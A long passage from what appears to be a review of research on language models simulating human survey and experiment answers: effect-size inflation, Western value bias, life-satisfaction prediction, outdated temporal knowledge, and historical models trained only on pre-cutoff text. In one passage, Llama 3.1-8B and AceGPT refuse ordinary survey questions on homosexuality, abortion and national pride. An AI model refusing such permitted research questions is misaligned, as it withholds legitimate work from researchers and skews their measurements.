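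The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. But the predicted effects were too large. In an article on the study, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says they were around twice the real size.

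To check whether GPT-4 had simply read the results, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at experiments that nobody had published or posted online by the time its training data ended. The correlation remained high, which rules out simple recall. GPT-4 had certainly read about similar experiments, but that is less of a problem, because human experts also draw on similar experiments when they make forecasts.

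One of Peng and colleagues' results shows why the precaution was necessary. Many people stick with the option they are given, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous published experiment but none in a new version of it. They had probably learned the textbook finding but could not apply it in an unfamiliar setting.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once. Correlations across the 606 effects were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. This may be because the treatments in a megastudy usually share one goal, such as getting more people vaccinated. Knowing that some opinions are easier to change than others doesn't help a forecaster in that case, because the task is to tell apart treatments that work about equally well.

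GPT-4 dates from 2023, but Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, also exaggerates effect sizes. It produced the 4.9-fold exaggeration in Park and colleagues' five experiments, and with demographic personas the median factor was 8.2. One of the five experiments had practically no effect on the human participants (Cohen's d = 0.04), but the effect was 0.23 with demographic personas and −0.16 with twins made from survey answers. Both simulated effects were statistically significant, so a researcher who trusted either simulation would have reported a discovery. The twins built with interviews correctly showed no significant effect.

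Training on real experiments may improve a model's predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small open model on individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, its predicted distributions of answers were 36% closer to the human ones than before training.

### Why averages are easier than individuals

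Let $T_i$ be 1 if person $i$ sees a message and 0 if not. The person's answer can be written as

$$Y_i = a + \tau T_i + u_i,$$

where $a$ is the average answer without the message, $\tau$ is the average effect of the message, and $u_i$ is everything particular to the person, including mood and carelessness. Researchers decide at random who sees the message, so in a large sample $u_i$ averages out to about the same value in both groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves $\tau$. A model can therefore predict the result of the experiment without knowing anything about $u_i$, which is exactly the part that a twin has to get right.

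The individual part is usually much larger. Suppose a message moves the average answer by 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable effect for a short text. If half the participants see it, a model that predicts $\tau$ perfectly and nothing else will correlate with individual answers at only about 0.10. The model would look nearly useless as a twin even though it forecast the experiment's result perfectly.

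None of this explains why the predicted effects are too large. Compressed spread probably accounts for little of the exaggeration in Park and colleagues' experiments. Their richest twins had 0.87 times the human spread on survey questions, and a similar ratio in the experiments would inflate effects by only about 15%. Most of the excess must come from the model's overreaction to the treatment. One plausible reason is that some human participants skim or misunderstand the text, whereas a model processes every word.

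Models predict results less well when the effect of one thing depends on another, for example when a message persuades older people but not younger ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of these interactions. Predicting an interaction like the one in the example requires information about how people's reactions differ, not just the average effect. Interactions are also harder to measure reliably in humans, so some of the misses may be due to errors in the original results.

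Bickley notes that the model's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone. Such forecasts can also do harm, because a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine posts could still help someone pick the most effective existing ones.

### People and places without data

Almost all of this evidence is American. Park and colleagues collected their data entirely in English and leave open whether interviews would help as much in other languages and cultures. The people in Twin-2K-500 all live in the United States, as did the participants in Ashokkumar and colleagues' 70 experiments. Even within those experiments, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In a study described in *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose between possible outcomes of about 300 published field experiments and was right roughly 78% of the time, but it did worse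 on experiments in non-Western settings and on those about gender. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) covers other countries but simulates groups, without interviews or individual records, so it can't show whether twins work there.

Nobody can make a twin of a person who left no answers. This includes living people who refuse surveys or whom interviewers never reach, and nearly everyone who has died. The model can only work from a general description, such as a woman of sixty in a Bulgarian village, and estimate a typical answer for such women. Even in Park and colleagues' American data, this was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. There would also be no real answer to compare the simulated one with. A long diary might stand in for an interview, but nobody can ask a dead diarist a new question to check the twin's answer.

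## Do models know how people in other countries think?

Most tests of how well models simulate people outside the United States look at whole countries. They might test whether a model can predict how satisfied Ethiopians are with their lives or how much Bulgarians trust the police. The real answers come from a few very large surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions. The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and covered more than 120 societies, and the European Social Survey does similar work in Europe.

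### Whose values does a model give when nobody names a country?

Researchers can ask a model about abortion or religion without naming a country, then check which country's survey results its answers most resemble. In early studies, which tested models now several generations old, the answers mostly resembled those from Western countries. Durmus and colleagues (2023), as Wang summarises their work, found that the answers were closer to some countries' results than to others, and that naming a country changed the answers but didn't make them match that country's results. Atari and colleagues (2023) gave models psychological tests. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the models' results were outliers among those of people worldwide and most resembled those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations.

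Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarizes a country's answers to ten questions as two numbers. The first runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, political participation and quality of life. On a map of 107 countries and territories, the models were near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to people's actual answers for most countries but did not eliminate the errors.

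Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with twelve models, most of them small or old. The prompts described the respondent only as a human being. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four developed in China, fell in its self-expressive half. Their average position was also very close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported. But the individual models were widely scattered. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which belong to the same model family, were about 3 units apart. So although the models seem to lean towards self-expression, they don't seem to share a single culture.

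*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It asked each model what percentage of "a population of adults" would choose each answer, first without naming a country, which gave the model's default, and then for each of 40 countries. Every model's default was close to where the same model placed Argentina and Uruguay, and for three of the four it was also close to the United States. This looks less Anglo-American than the earlier results, although estimating a population's answers is a different task from answering as an unspecified human being. On the paper's version of the map, the defaults were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position, while the centre of the map was on average only 0.40 units away.

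Western bias doesn't explain every error. In *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models simulated Americans' tastes in music and greatly overstated how many genres people liked. The errors depended little on how WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) the respondents were.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

The obvious remedy is to name the person's country in the prompt, which can also include whatever else a survey recorded about them. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tried this with 64,000 people from the World Values Survey, a thousand from each of 64 countries. They gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 each person's country, income, health, education, sense of freedom and other facts, and had them predict the person's life satisfaction on a scale up to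 10.

The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. A linear regression, the standard statistical method for this kind of prediction, was off by 1.37. The regression had the advantage of learning from the real answers of other people in the same countries. Still, the worst model's average error was about 0.4 points larger, which is roughly how much losing a job lowers a person's life satisfaction. A health ministry would probably be most interested in people who rated their lives at 4 or below. All the methods did worst for these people, and the models' errors were especially large.

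The country had little effect on the models' predictions. After adjusting for personal circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries fell within half a point of the American level, and with Llama 3.3 they fell within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than would be expected from their circumstances, but the predictions showed almost none of this difference. The models also predicted nearly the same effect of income everywhere, although money makes more difference to life satisfaction in poorer countries. Errors were generally larger where incomes were lower and fewer people used the internet.

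Newer models still underestimate how much people differ. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) gave six recent models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Within income groups, people's real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The models' predictions varied less, by 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

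However, the models reproduced the pattern of variation fairly well. Poorer people differ more from one another in life satisfaction than richer people do, and all six models' predictions showed this, even after Powdthavee adjusted for their smaller overall spread. In a follow-up with 2,000 profiles, Powdthavee varied only the stated income. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted higher satisfaction at higher incomes, but the spread of its predictions did not shrink steadily as income rose. Deleting income from the profiles left the original pattern almost intact. The larger predicted spread among poorer people must therefore come from other facts in their profiles, such as employment or material hardship, rather than from a general rule about income.

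### Singapore

Average errors across dozens of countries are little help in finding which groups within a country models simulate least accurately. Singapore is a good place to study this because it has large Chinese, Malay and Indian populations and several major religions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* simulated 2,012 Singaporean respondents with GPT-5.4, using 14 facts about each. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a simulated respondent gave the same answer as the real one about 40% of the time. Putting all the questions in one prompt was much cheaper than asking them separately, and no less accurate.

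The simulated Singaporeans were too favourable to immigration. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), they scored 2.00 on whether immigrants fill important jobs, compared with 1.24 for real respondents. They were also more accepting of divorce, scoring about 6 on a ten-point scale where real respondents scored 4.1. But they were stricter about dishonesty. Almost all of them said it is never justifiable to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, and they averaged 1.00 on that question, while real respondents averaged 2.51. A simple correction for their liberal views on immigration and divorce would therefore have made some of their other answers less accurate.

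*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict the most common answer to each of 214 questions within different groups of Singaporeans. For 48 groups that combined two traits, such as ethnicity and age, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, was right 57.4% of the time. Among combinations of age and ethnicity, seven smaller models were least accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44, averaging 38.1%, and most accurate for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, averaging 48.9%. In general, predictions were most accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas.

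Ethnicity explains only part of this. The smaller models did about as badly for Chinese Buddhists (44.4%) as for Malay Muslims (44.0%), and better for Chinese Protestants (49.4%). The survey included only 41 Malays aged 35 to 44, so some of the error for them may be noise. The direction of the bias is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Africa, South Asia and small societies

The large comparisons include few African and South Asian countries. Daryani and colleagues' study, for example, covers 40 countries, but only two in Sub-Saharan Africa (Nigeria and Zimbabwe) and two in South Asia (India and Pakistan).

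Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models greatly overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted that people there would be about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. When the researchers added to the prompt that life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions, the predictions fell but were still too high. Predictions for Latin American countries also changed, although the added text did not mention them.

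*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas on how individualist or collectivist they were, and compared the scores with World Values Survey results for ten countries. The answers were more individualist than the survey results by 0.76 points on average, by 0.82 in India and by 1.85 in Nigeria. The gap was larger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed in those about authority at work. The models were giving advice rather than simulating survey responses, so the study doesn't show how accurately the models would have predicted a Nigerian poll. But the results suggest that a Nigerian who asks for advice about a marriage may get an answer at odds with what most Nigerians value.

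All of these studies depend on national surveys, which can't show how well models represent small-scale societies such as groups of foragers or herders, because a sample of one or two thousand people would include few or none of their members. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that even the World Values Survey probably underrepresents speakers of minority languages and people without internet access. Models may well be less accurate for all these groups than the national results suggest, but finding out would require separate surveys.

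### What a country's name adds

When a model does get a country roughly right, it could be combining what it knows about the country with what the prompt tells it about each person. Wang tested this by taking the persona prompt apart. The full prompt held up to 20 facts about each of 685 respondents per country, from age to trade union membership, and two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered in the respondents' place. The correlations below are medians over the study's 42 European Social Survey questions, and those with a model are for Qwen, the better of the two:

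| Basis of the estimate | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Model given sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Model given sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Model given the country only | 0.52 |
| Model given all 20 facts | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, no model | 0.55 |
| Region and national income, no model | 0.62 |

The country's name accounts for the whole improvement, and it works just as well without any facts about the person. Adding personal details brought no consistent gain, and information about education, work and income made the country averages slightly less accurate. Wang concludes that the name sets a single expectation about the country, which the other facts hardly change.

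A model might tell Finns from Bulgarians without being given the country's name, because the two populations differ in education, religion and much else that appears in the respondents' profiles. Wang tested whether the name matters by giving every respondent the wrong country and leaving the other facts unchanged. On the 29 questions where higher numbers meant more of what the question asked about, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong name. A wrong name was worse than none, which could only happen if the model used the name. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak, since its confidence interval only just excludes zero, but the large effect of adding the right name also suggests that the model uses it.

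However, when the prompt named the wrong country, the simulated averages matched that country hardly any better than the respondents' real one. The other facts in the prompt probably weakened the name's effect, because they contained many clues to the real country. A statistical classifier could guess the country from them 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. These clues also explain how the correlation could reach 0.40 when the prompt named no country.

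### How the answer scale reversed the ranking

Qwen's backward rankings came almost entirely from questions with reversed scales, and on these the country's name usually made the ranking worse. One such question asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and a higher number on its five-point scale means less agreement. Real respondents saw a card that explained the numbers, but the model was given only the range from 1 to 5. If it correctly predicts that Swedes are more accepting than Hungarians but treats 5 as the most accepting answer, it will give Swedes the higher number and rank the two countries backwards. The correlation on this question was −0.82, which requires about as much information about the countries as +0.82 would.

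Wang tested this explanation by asking 22 questions in four versions, with or without the country's name and with or without words labeling the ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, naming the country helped on questions with ordinary scales and hurt on those with reversed scales. When words labeled the ends, naming the country helped on every question with an ordinary scale and on eight of the ten with reversed scales. Llama showed the same pattern. Studies that present the scale differently can therefore reach different conclusions about a model's knowledge of a country even if that knowledge is the same.

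### Bulgarians as individuals, and Bulgaria's neighbours

A model can't distinguish one Bulgarian from another by the country's name. In the main runs, the median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was at most 0.028. Labeling the ends of the scale with words raised it to 0.079 on the 22 questions, but a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21. When Wang reran the same simulation, 95% of the variation among the simulated people in a country turned out to be random.

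The model's country averages were not very good either. Wang compared them with estimates made without a language model, using only the averages of each country's neighbours. With all answer scales converted to 0–1, the neighbour-based estimate was off by 0.056 on the median question and the model by 0.180, about three times as much. The neighbour-based estimates were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. They were only slightly better at ranking the countries, and their ranking advantage over the country-only prompt was within the random variation between runs. The model's main errors were that its answers were too high for every country, by an average of 0.36 scale points for Finland and 1.40 for Bulgaria, and that they differed far too little between countries.

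Researchers who already have surveys from the neighbouring countries should therefore use those. Where the neighbours have no surveys either, a model might still give a rough ranking, but the researcher would have no way to check which questions it had ranked backwards.

### Do stronger models do better?

Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B are tiny by current standards, so these figures shouldn't be taken as the limit of the method. Daryani and colleagues tested newer models, which placed countries quite well. When the prompt named the country, the average distance from its real position on the map fell to between 0.15 units for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen, compared with 0.40 if every country were put at the centre. The models mostly kept countries as far apart as they really are, though Claude's differences on the traditional–secular scale were only 0.65 times the real ones.

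Some of this improvement may be due to the method. Daryani and colleagues asked the model for percentages in a whole country rather than having it play citizens one by one, and direct estimates also beat role-play in Gong and colleagues' American test. Their study also does not compare the model with the neighbours' average, so it does not show whether a current model would beat that average. It covers only national averages, so it is not evidence that stronger models can use a short description to tell two Bulgarians apart.

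A slight Western lean also remained, with all the models except Gemini placing countries too far towards self-expression. But a simple shortage of training text does not explain the pattern of errors. Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had four of the five largest errors, even though there is plenty of Japanese and Korean text online, while Iran and Kyrgyzstan had some of the smallest. This seems to conflict with Pataranutaporn and colleagues' finding that errors rise as internet use falls, although they studied life satisfaction, using older models and individual profiles. A lack of text may matter more for some subjects than for others.

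### Knowledge of a public, or of its reputation?

A model that ranks countries correctly may have learned how their people answer surveys, or only what others write about them. Terracciano and colleagues (2005) found that raters in 49 cultures agreed with one another about what the typical member of a nation was like, but their descriptions did not match the average measured personality of its people. Wang suggests that a model could likewise tell countries apart by reproducing widely shared beliefs about them. Wang also cites Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), who gave models national personas and found that the models rated Western European nations more favourably than those of Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa.

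Several signs suggest that models rely on countries' reputations. In Wang's study, Qwen ranked countries most accurately on trust in the police, parliament and the courts, which journalists and scholars write about constantly. It did badly on how people feel about their household income and how safe they feel walking alone after dark, which have no well-known international ranking. This is suggestive at best, since misread scales also contributed to the bad results. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* provides stronger evidence. Japan was the only one of its ten countries for which the models' answers were too collectivist, which fits the traditional image of Japan better than what the Japanese now tell pollsters.

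Pataranutaporn and colleagues found something similar when models predicted life satisfaction. Three of the four models treated education as a strong source of it, although education matters little once income and employment are taken into account. The researchers suspected that the models were following the way people talk about education, and tested this with fake research papers. The papers claimed that listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied with life and that having a dinosaur companion made them less so. They then asked the models about activities whose wording fell between the two, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or befriending creatures that speak riddles. The papers mentioned none of these, but the predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually between the two extremes as the wording changed, while Claude's hardly moved. Generalising from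 similar wording is often sensible, and a person given the same papers might do it too, but it can mislead when a fact that sounds important, such as a university degree, has little effect on the outcome.

This evidence doesn't prove that models get their accurate results only from countries' reputations. The World Values Survey publishes its data, so newer models may also have learned some of its results directly. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing models on countries where public opinion has recently moved away from the country's reputation, using survey results too new to be in the training data.

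### Asking in the local language

Studies have found inconsistent results from prompting in the local language, which might help if English text contains mainly outsiders' views of a country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* covered seven languages and found that local-language prompts made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but barely changed GPT-5.4's. Stating the person's country had a large effect on all three models. Daryani and colleagues cite work by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026), among others, as evidence that changing the language does not consistently reduce the Western lean.

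So far, there is no general rule that asking in the local language makes a simulation more accurate. Language is a vague clue to nationality, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid or Lima, and text in other languages can also carry Western assumptions. Naous and colleagues (2024), whom Wang cites, found that models favoured Western over Arab names, foods and the like even in Arabic, including models built specifically for Arabic. A researcher would have to test the particular model and language against real answers, and should name the country whichever language they use.

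### Are the measurements stable enough to mean anything?

Khan and colleagues (2025) object to measuring a model's cultural profile at all. They tested five leading models and reported that trivial changes to the format of the questions altered the profiles, that a model's closeness to a culture on some questions did not predict its closeness on others, and that prompts could not reliably make a model adopt a particular culture's views. If they are right, a result such as "this model thinks like a Dane" may depend more on the questionnaire than on the model.

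Nguyen and Ahmad put numbers on the first of these problems. They asked each question in 30 wordings, with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The change of tone alone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between real countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually not by much (the standard deviation was 1.2 on a ten-point scale). For each model and question, they then calculated

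$$\text{noise ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{repeats}} + s_{\text{wordings}}}{s_{\text{models}}},$$

where the top line adds the standard deviations of a model's answers over repeated runs and over different wordings, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of the average answers of the different models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means that the noise in one model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models.

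This is a good reason not to rank models by culture, but a weaker reason to doubt the Western lean. The ratio's denominator measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model had the same strong Western lean, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio enormous, however far the models were from Pakistan. The lean was also one of the few results that held up when the tone changed, since a friendly or combative tone on average pushed the models even further towards self-expression.

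Another reply is that the instability depends on what the model is asked. Nguyen and Ahmad told models to be an unspecified human being and give one answer, so small changes in wording could affect the answer a great deal. Liu and colleagues (2026), whose results Daryani and colleagues cite, asked for the percentages of people choosing each answer in particular countries. The percentages from original and reworded prompts correlated at more than 0.96. This suggests that the estimates are repeatable, though they could be repeatedly wrong. The two sets of results don't really conflict, because a model can have a vague and changeable position of its own and still give steady estimates for a country such as Denmark.

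Refusals are another problem. Llama 3.1-8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in any wording, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, did not answer the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore could not place either model on the map. Questions like these are among those on which countries differ most, so leaving them out would make countries look more alike than they are.

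### Countries that change

Daryani and colleagues mainly tested whether models' answers reflect how countries have changed, using surveys from about 1999 to 2023. When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers for a country best matched a survey taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Adding the latest survey's year to the prompt did not bring the answers closer to that survey's results.

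The models also underestimated how far values had moved in ten countries that had changed steadily in one direction. The median movement in the models' answers was between 45% (Claude) and 68% (Qwen) of the real movement. In four countries that had hardly changed, the models' answers moved more than the survey results did. Most of the 40 countries became more secular and self-expressive over the period, so a model could get the direction right for most of them by predicting that shift for every country.

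To test whether a model's answers reflect when a country changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the time periods. For instance, they compared the model's change for 2005 to 2012 with the country's real change for 2012 to 2017. If the model had the timing right, shuffling should make the match worse. It clearly did for Gemini but made no difference for Qwen, and the results for Claude and GPT depended on which countries the test included.

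The models did worst on the six countries where survey answers moved one way and then back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Across four models, that made 24 cases, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of them, counting only sharp reversals at least half as large as the real ones. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe reversed at the right time, but the reversal was only 19% as large as the real one.

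A model that had memorised the survey's published results should reproduce Zimbabwe's reversal as easily as its latest position. The errors look more like the result of combining a general impression of each country, a few years out of date, with an assumption that societies become more liberal over time. Daryani and colleagues caution that the models may contain better information about the past that simply mentioning the year doesn't bring out. But the changes they studied all took place within about 25 years, a period that models' training texts cover far better than any earlier one.

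## How is a model built that has read only old texts?

Naming a year in the prompt did little to bring Daryani and colleagues' models up to date, and telling a model to forget recent years doesn't work well either. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), tells the model to use only knowledge from before a given year and to assume that it never learned anything later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions on nine models with 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The prompt set a date on which all the questions were still open. Some of the outcomes came before the end of a model's training data and others came after it, so a model that truly ignored later knowledge would forecast both groups equally well. The paper concludes that telling a model to ignore an outcome does not make it forecast as if it had never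 learned that outcome.

A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, reflect both the old and the recent text in its training data, and a prompt doesn't change them. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the Second World War. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. The alternative is to train a model from scratch without later text, so that there is no hindsight to suppress.

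### Talkie-1930

The best-known example is Talkie-1930. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it as the largest historical model they were aware of. It has 13 billion parameters and was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works from before 1931 has expired. They kept mainly to English because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents, and they are native English speakers.

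Every page had to go from paper to digital text. Most archives have done this with optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies the letters in a scanned image. Older OCR systems make many mistakes on complicated layouts and dirty scans. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, the Emerald City became the "Emerald Cit4". To measure the effect of these errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts that the model is not supposed to see. The team is therefore developing its own OCR system for old print.

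Levine and colleagues next had to remove text from 1931 or later. A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a modern book, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. They built a classifier to detect short runs of words that would be out of place before 1931 and used it to filter out whole documents.

The result was a base model, which only continues text. To make it converse, the team first trained it on questions and answers taken from old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. This was not enough, so they then had Talkie answer newly generated prompts and trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred. Claude's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team trained Talkie on selected conversations between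 it and Claude Opus 4.6.

### How researchers find leaks

The simplest way to find a leak is to ask the model about events later than its training texts. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues say this answer came from an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, but the 13-billion version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

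A broader test measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of later events. If the model gives a text the probability $P$, its surprise is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P}{\text{length of the text in bytes}},$$

where a byte is about one letter of English. Levine and colleagues calculated this for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is roughly what one would expect from a model without later knowledge, since the world of 1935 was still much like that of 1930. But leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s would also make the rise more gradual, and the curve alone can't separate the two explanations.

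Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on several historical models and found that surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff. It stayed roughly flat for a modern model, which suggests that the rise did not occur just because later events are harder to describe. They also tested recall, because a few leaked books would hardly affect an average over thousands of events. They asked about 1,744 events and counted how often a model added at least one correct detail that was not in the question. The conversational version of Talkie did so for 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, or about nine events out of 1,025. TimeCapsule, a much smaller model, showed no leaks, but it recalled only 0.5% of the events it could have read about. A model's failure to recall later events is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked,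 unless the model can recall events from before its cutoff.

For simulating opinions, the most worrying leak may be of later social values, which none of these tests can detect. Luo and colleagues note that a model could pick up such values from after its cutoff, and that finding them would require someone to draw out particular answers and judge them. For example, a model might never mention the United Nations but still have absorbed a later view of marriage or empire.

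### Other models in English

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. They traced one leak of later text to the library catalogue, which may give only the year in which a series began. A filter set to 1913 therefore lets in every later volume of a series that started before then. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because its training data included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which started in 1882. An earlier version contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which the catalogue dated to 1789.

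*History LLMs*, a Zurich project, has trained a family of models called Ranke-4B. According to a summary on daily.dev, the models have 4 billion parameters, were trained on 80 billion tokens of text, and have cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Historians could use them to compare models with cutoffs before and after an event such as the First World War. DGoettlich, writing for the project in an online exchange, explained that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when there are several possibilities (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). During training, the team also checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

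TimeCapsule is the smallest of these English models, with 1.2 billion parameters. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) collected 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875, about 16 billion words. They report that no year after 1875 appears in the text, but this check would miss later text that doesn't mention a year. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier model from the same project produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

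Grigorian and Yaghoobian are most interested in how the model handles words whose modern meanings it never learned. Given "computer", it wrote about an enlarged and diseased lung. They interpret this as a meaningful series of Victorian associations, from calculation to statistics on disease and death. A simpler explanation is that a small model drifted into the language of a medical report, since about 7% of its training documents are medical. Deciding between these explanations would require many such examples and a comparison with other rare words.

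### Classical Chinese books without dates

English library books usually come with a year of publication, but Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had to work without one because the open collections of old Chinese texts give at best a dynasty for each book. Many files also come from twentieth-century editions that mix modern notes with the original. Style is little help in dating a text, because literary Chinese changed so slowly that a preface from 1890 looks much like one from 1790.

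Liu wanted a model of texts written before 1840, the conventional start of modern Chinese history. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus included some twentieth-century texts, but most of it was much older, and only about 1.5% came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644. Liu discovered the mistake when the model, given the names of the Qing reigns up to the one current in 1840, continued with the next reign, which began in 1851.

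For the second attempt, Liu started with 14,934 books. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted most of them by date, using their titles, categories and opening characters, but wrote none of the training text. Liu kept the large Buddhist and Daoist canons whole and dropped the books that couldn't be dated. Liu also used rules to remove paragraphs that mentioned late reign names, modern scholars or publishers. This left 12,262 books with 1.28 billion characters, which Liu used to train a model with 983 million parameters.

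Liu searched the clean corpus for signs of later text other than the words the rules had deleted, since searching for those words could only confirm that the rules had run. The search found at least four books that were probably written after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. It also found prefaces from the 1840s, which remained because the rules only removed reign names from 1851 onwards. The four books make up 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the rest of the later text.

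To find the boundary in the model itself, Liu used official annals of the Qing dynasty, which scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927 and which narrate events year by year. Let $h$ be the surprise per character. The measure compares the historical model with a modern one, before and after the cutoff:

$$\frac{h_{\text{historical}}/h_{\text{modern}}\ \text{for events after 1840}}{h_{\text{historical}}/h_{\text{modern}}\ \text{for events up to 1820}} = \frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38.$$

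When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with modern models, the ratio of their surprise to the original modern model's was about 1. With Lüshi-1840, the ratio rose gradually, starting well before 1840. It was 0.88 for events of the 1770s, 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s, and the rise sped up in the 1820s. Liu attributes this pattern to officials writing the chronicle of a reign after it had ended. They compiled the one for 1821 to 1850 in 1856, so texts written before 1840 include little official history of the 1820s and 1830s. Liu puts the model's real boundary nearer 1820.

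A controlled comparison supports this explanation. Liu trained two smaller models that differed only in whether the corpus included some later texts, mainly court records, equal to 2.7% of the extended corpus's original size. The extra text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models' results began to diverge in the 1820s. But surprise also rose for some models trained on older text without an 1840 cutoff, including one whose training text contained the annals, so a rising curve alone doesn't establish a date. None of Liu's tests on the finished model detected the later material still in its corpus.

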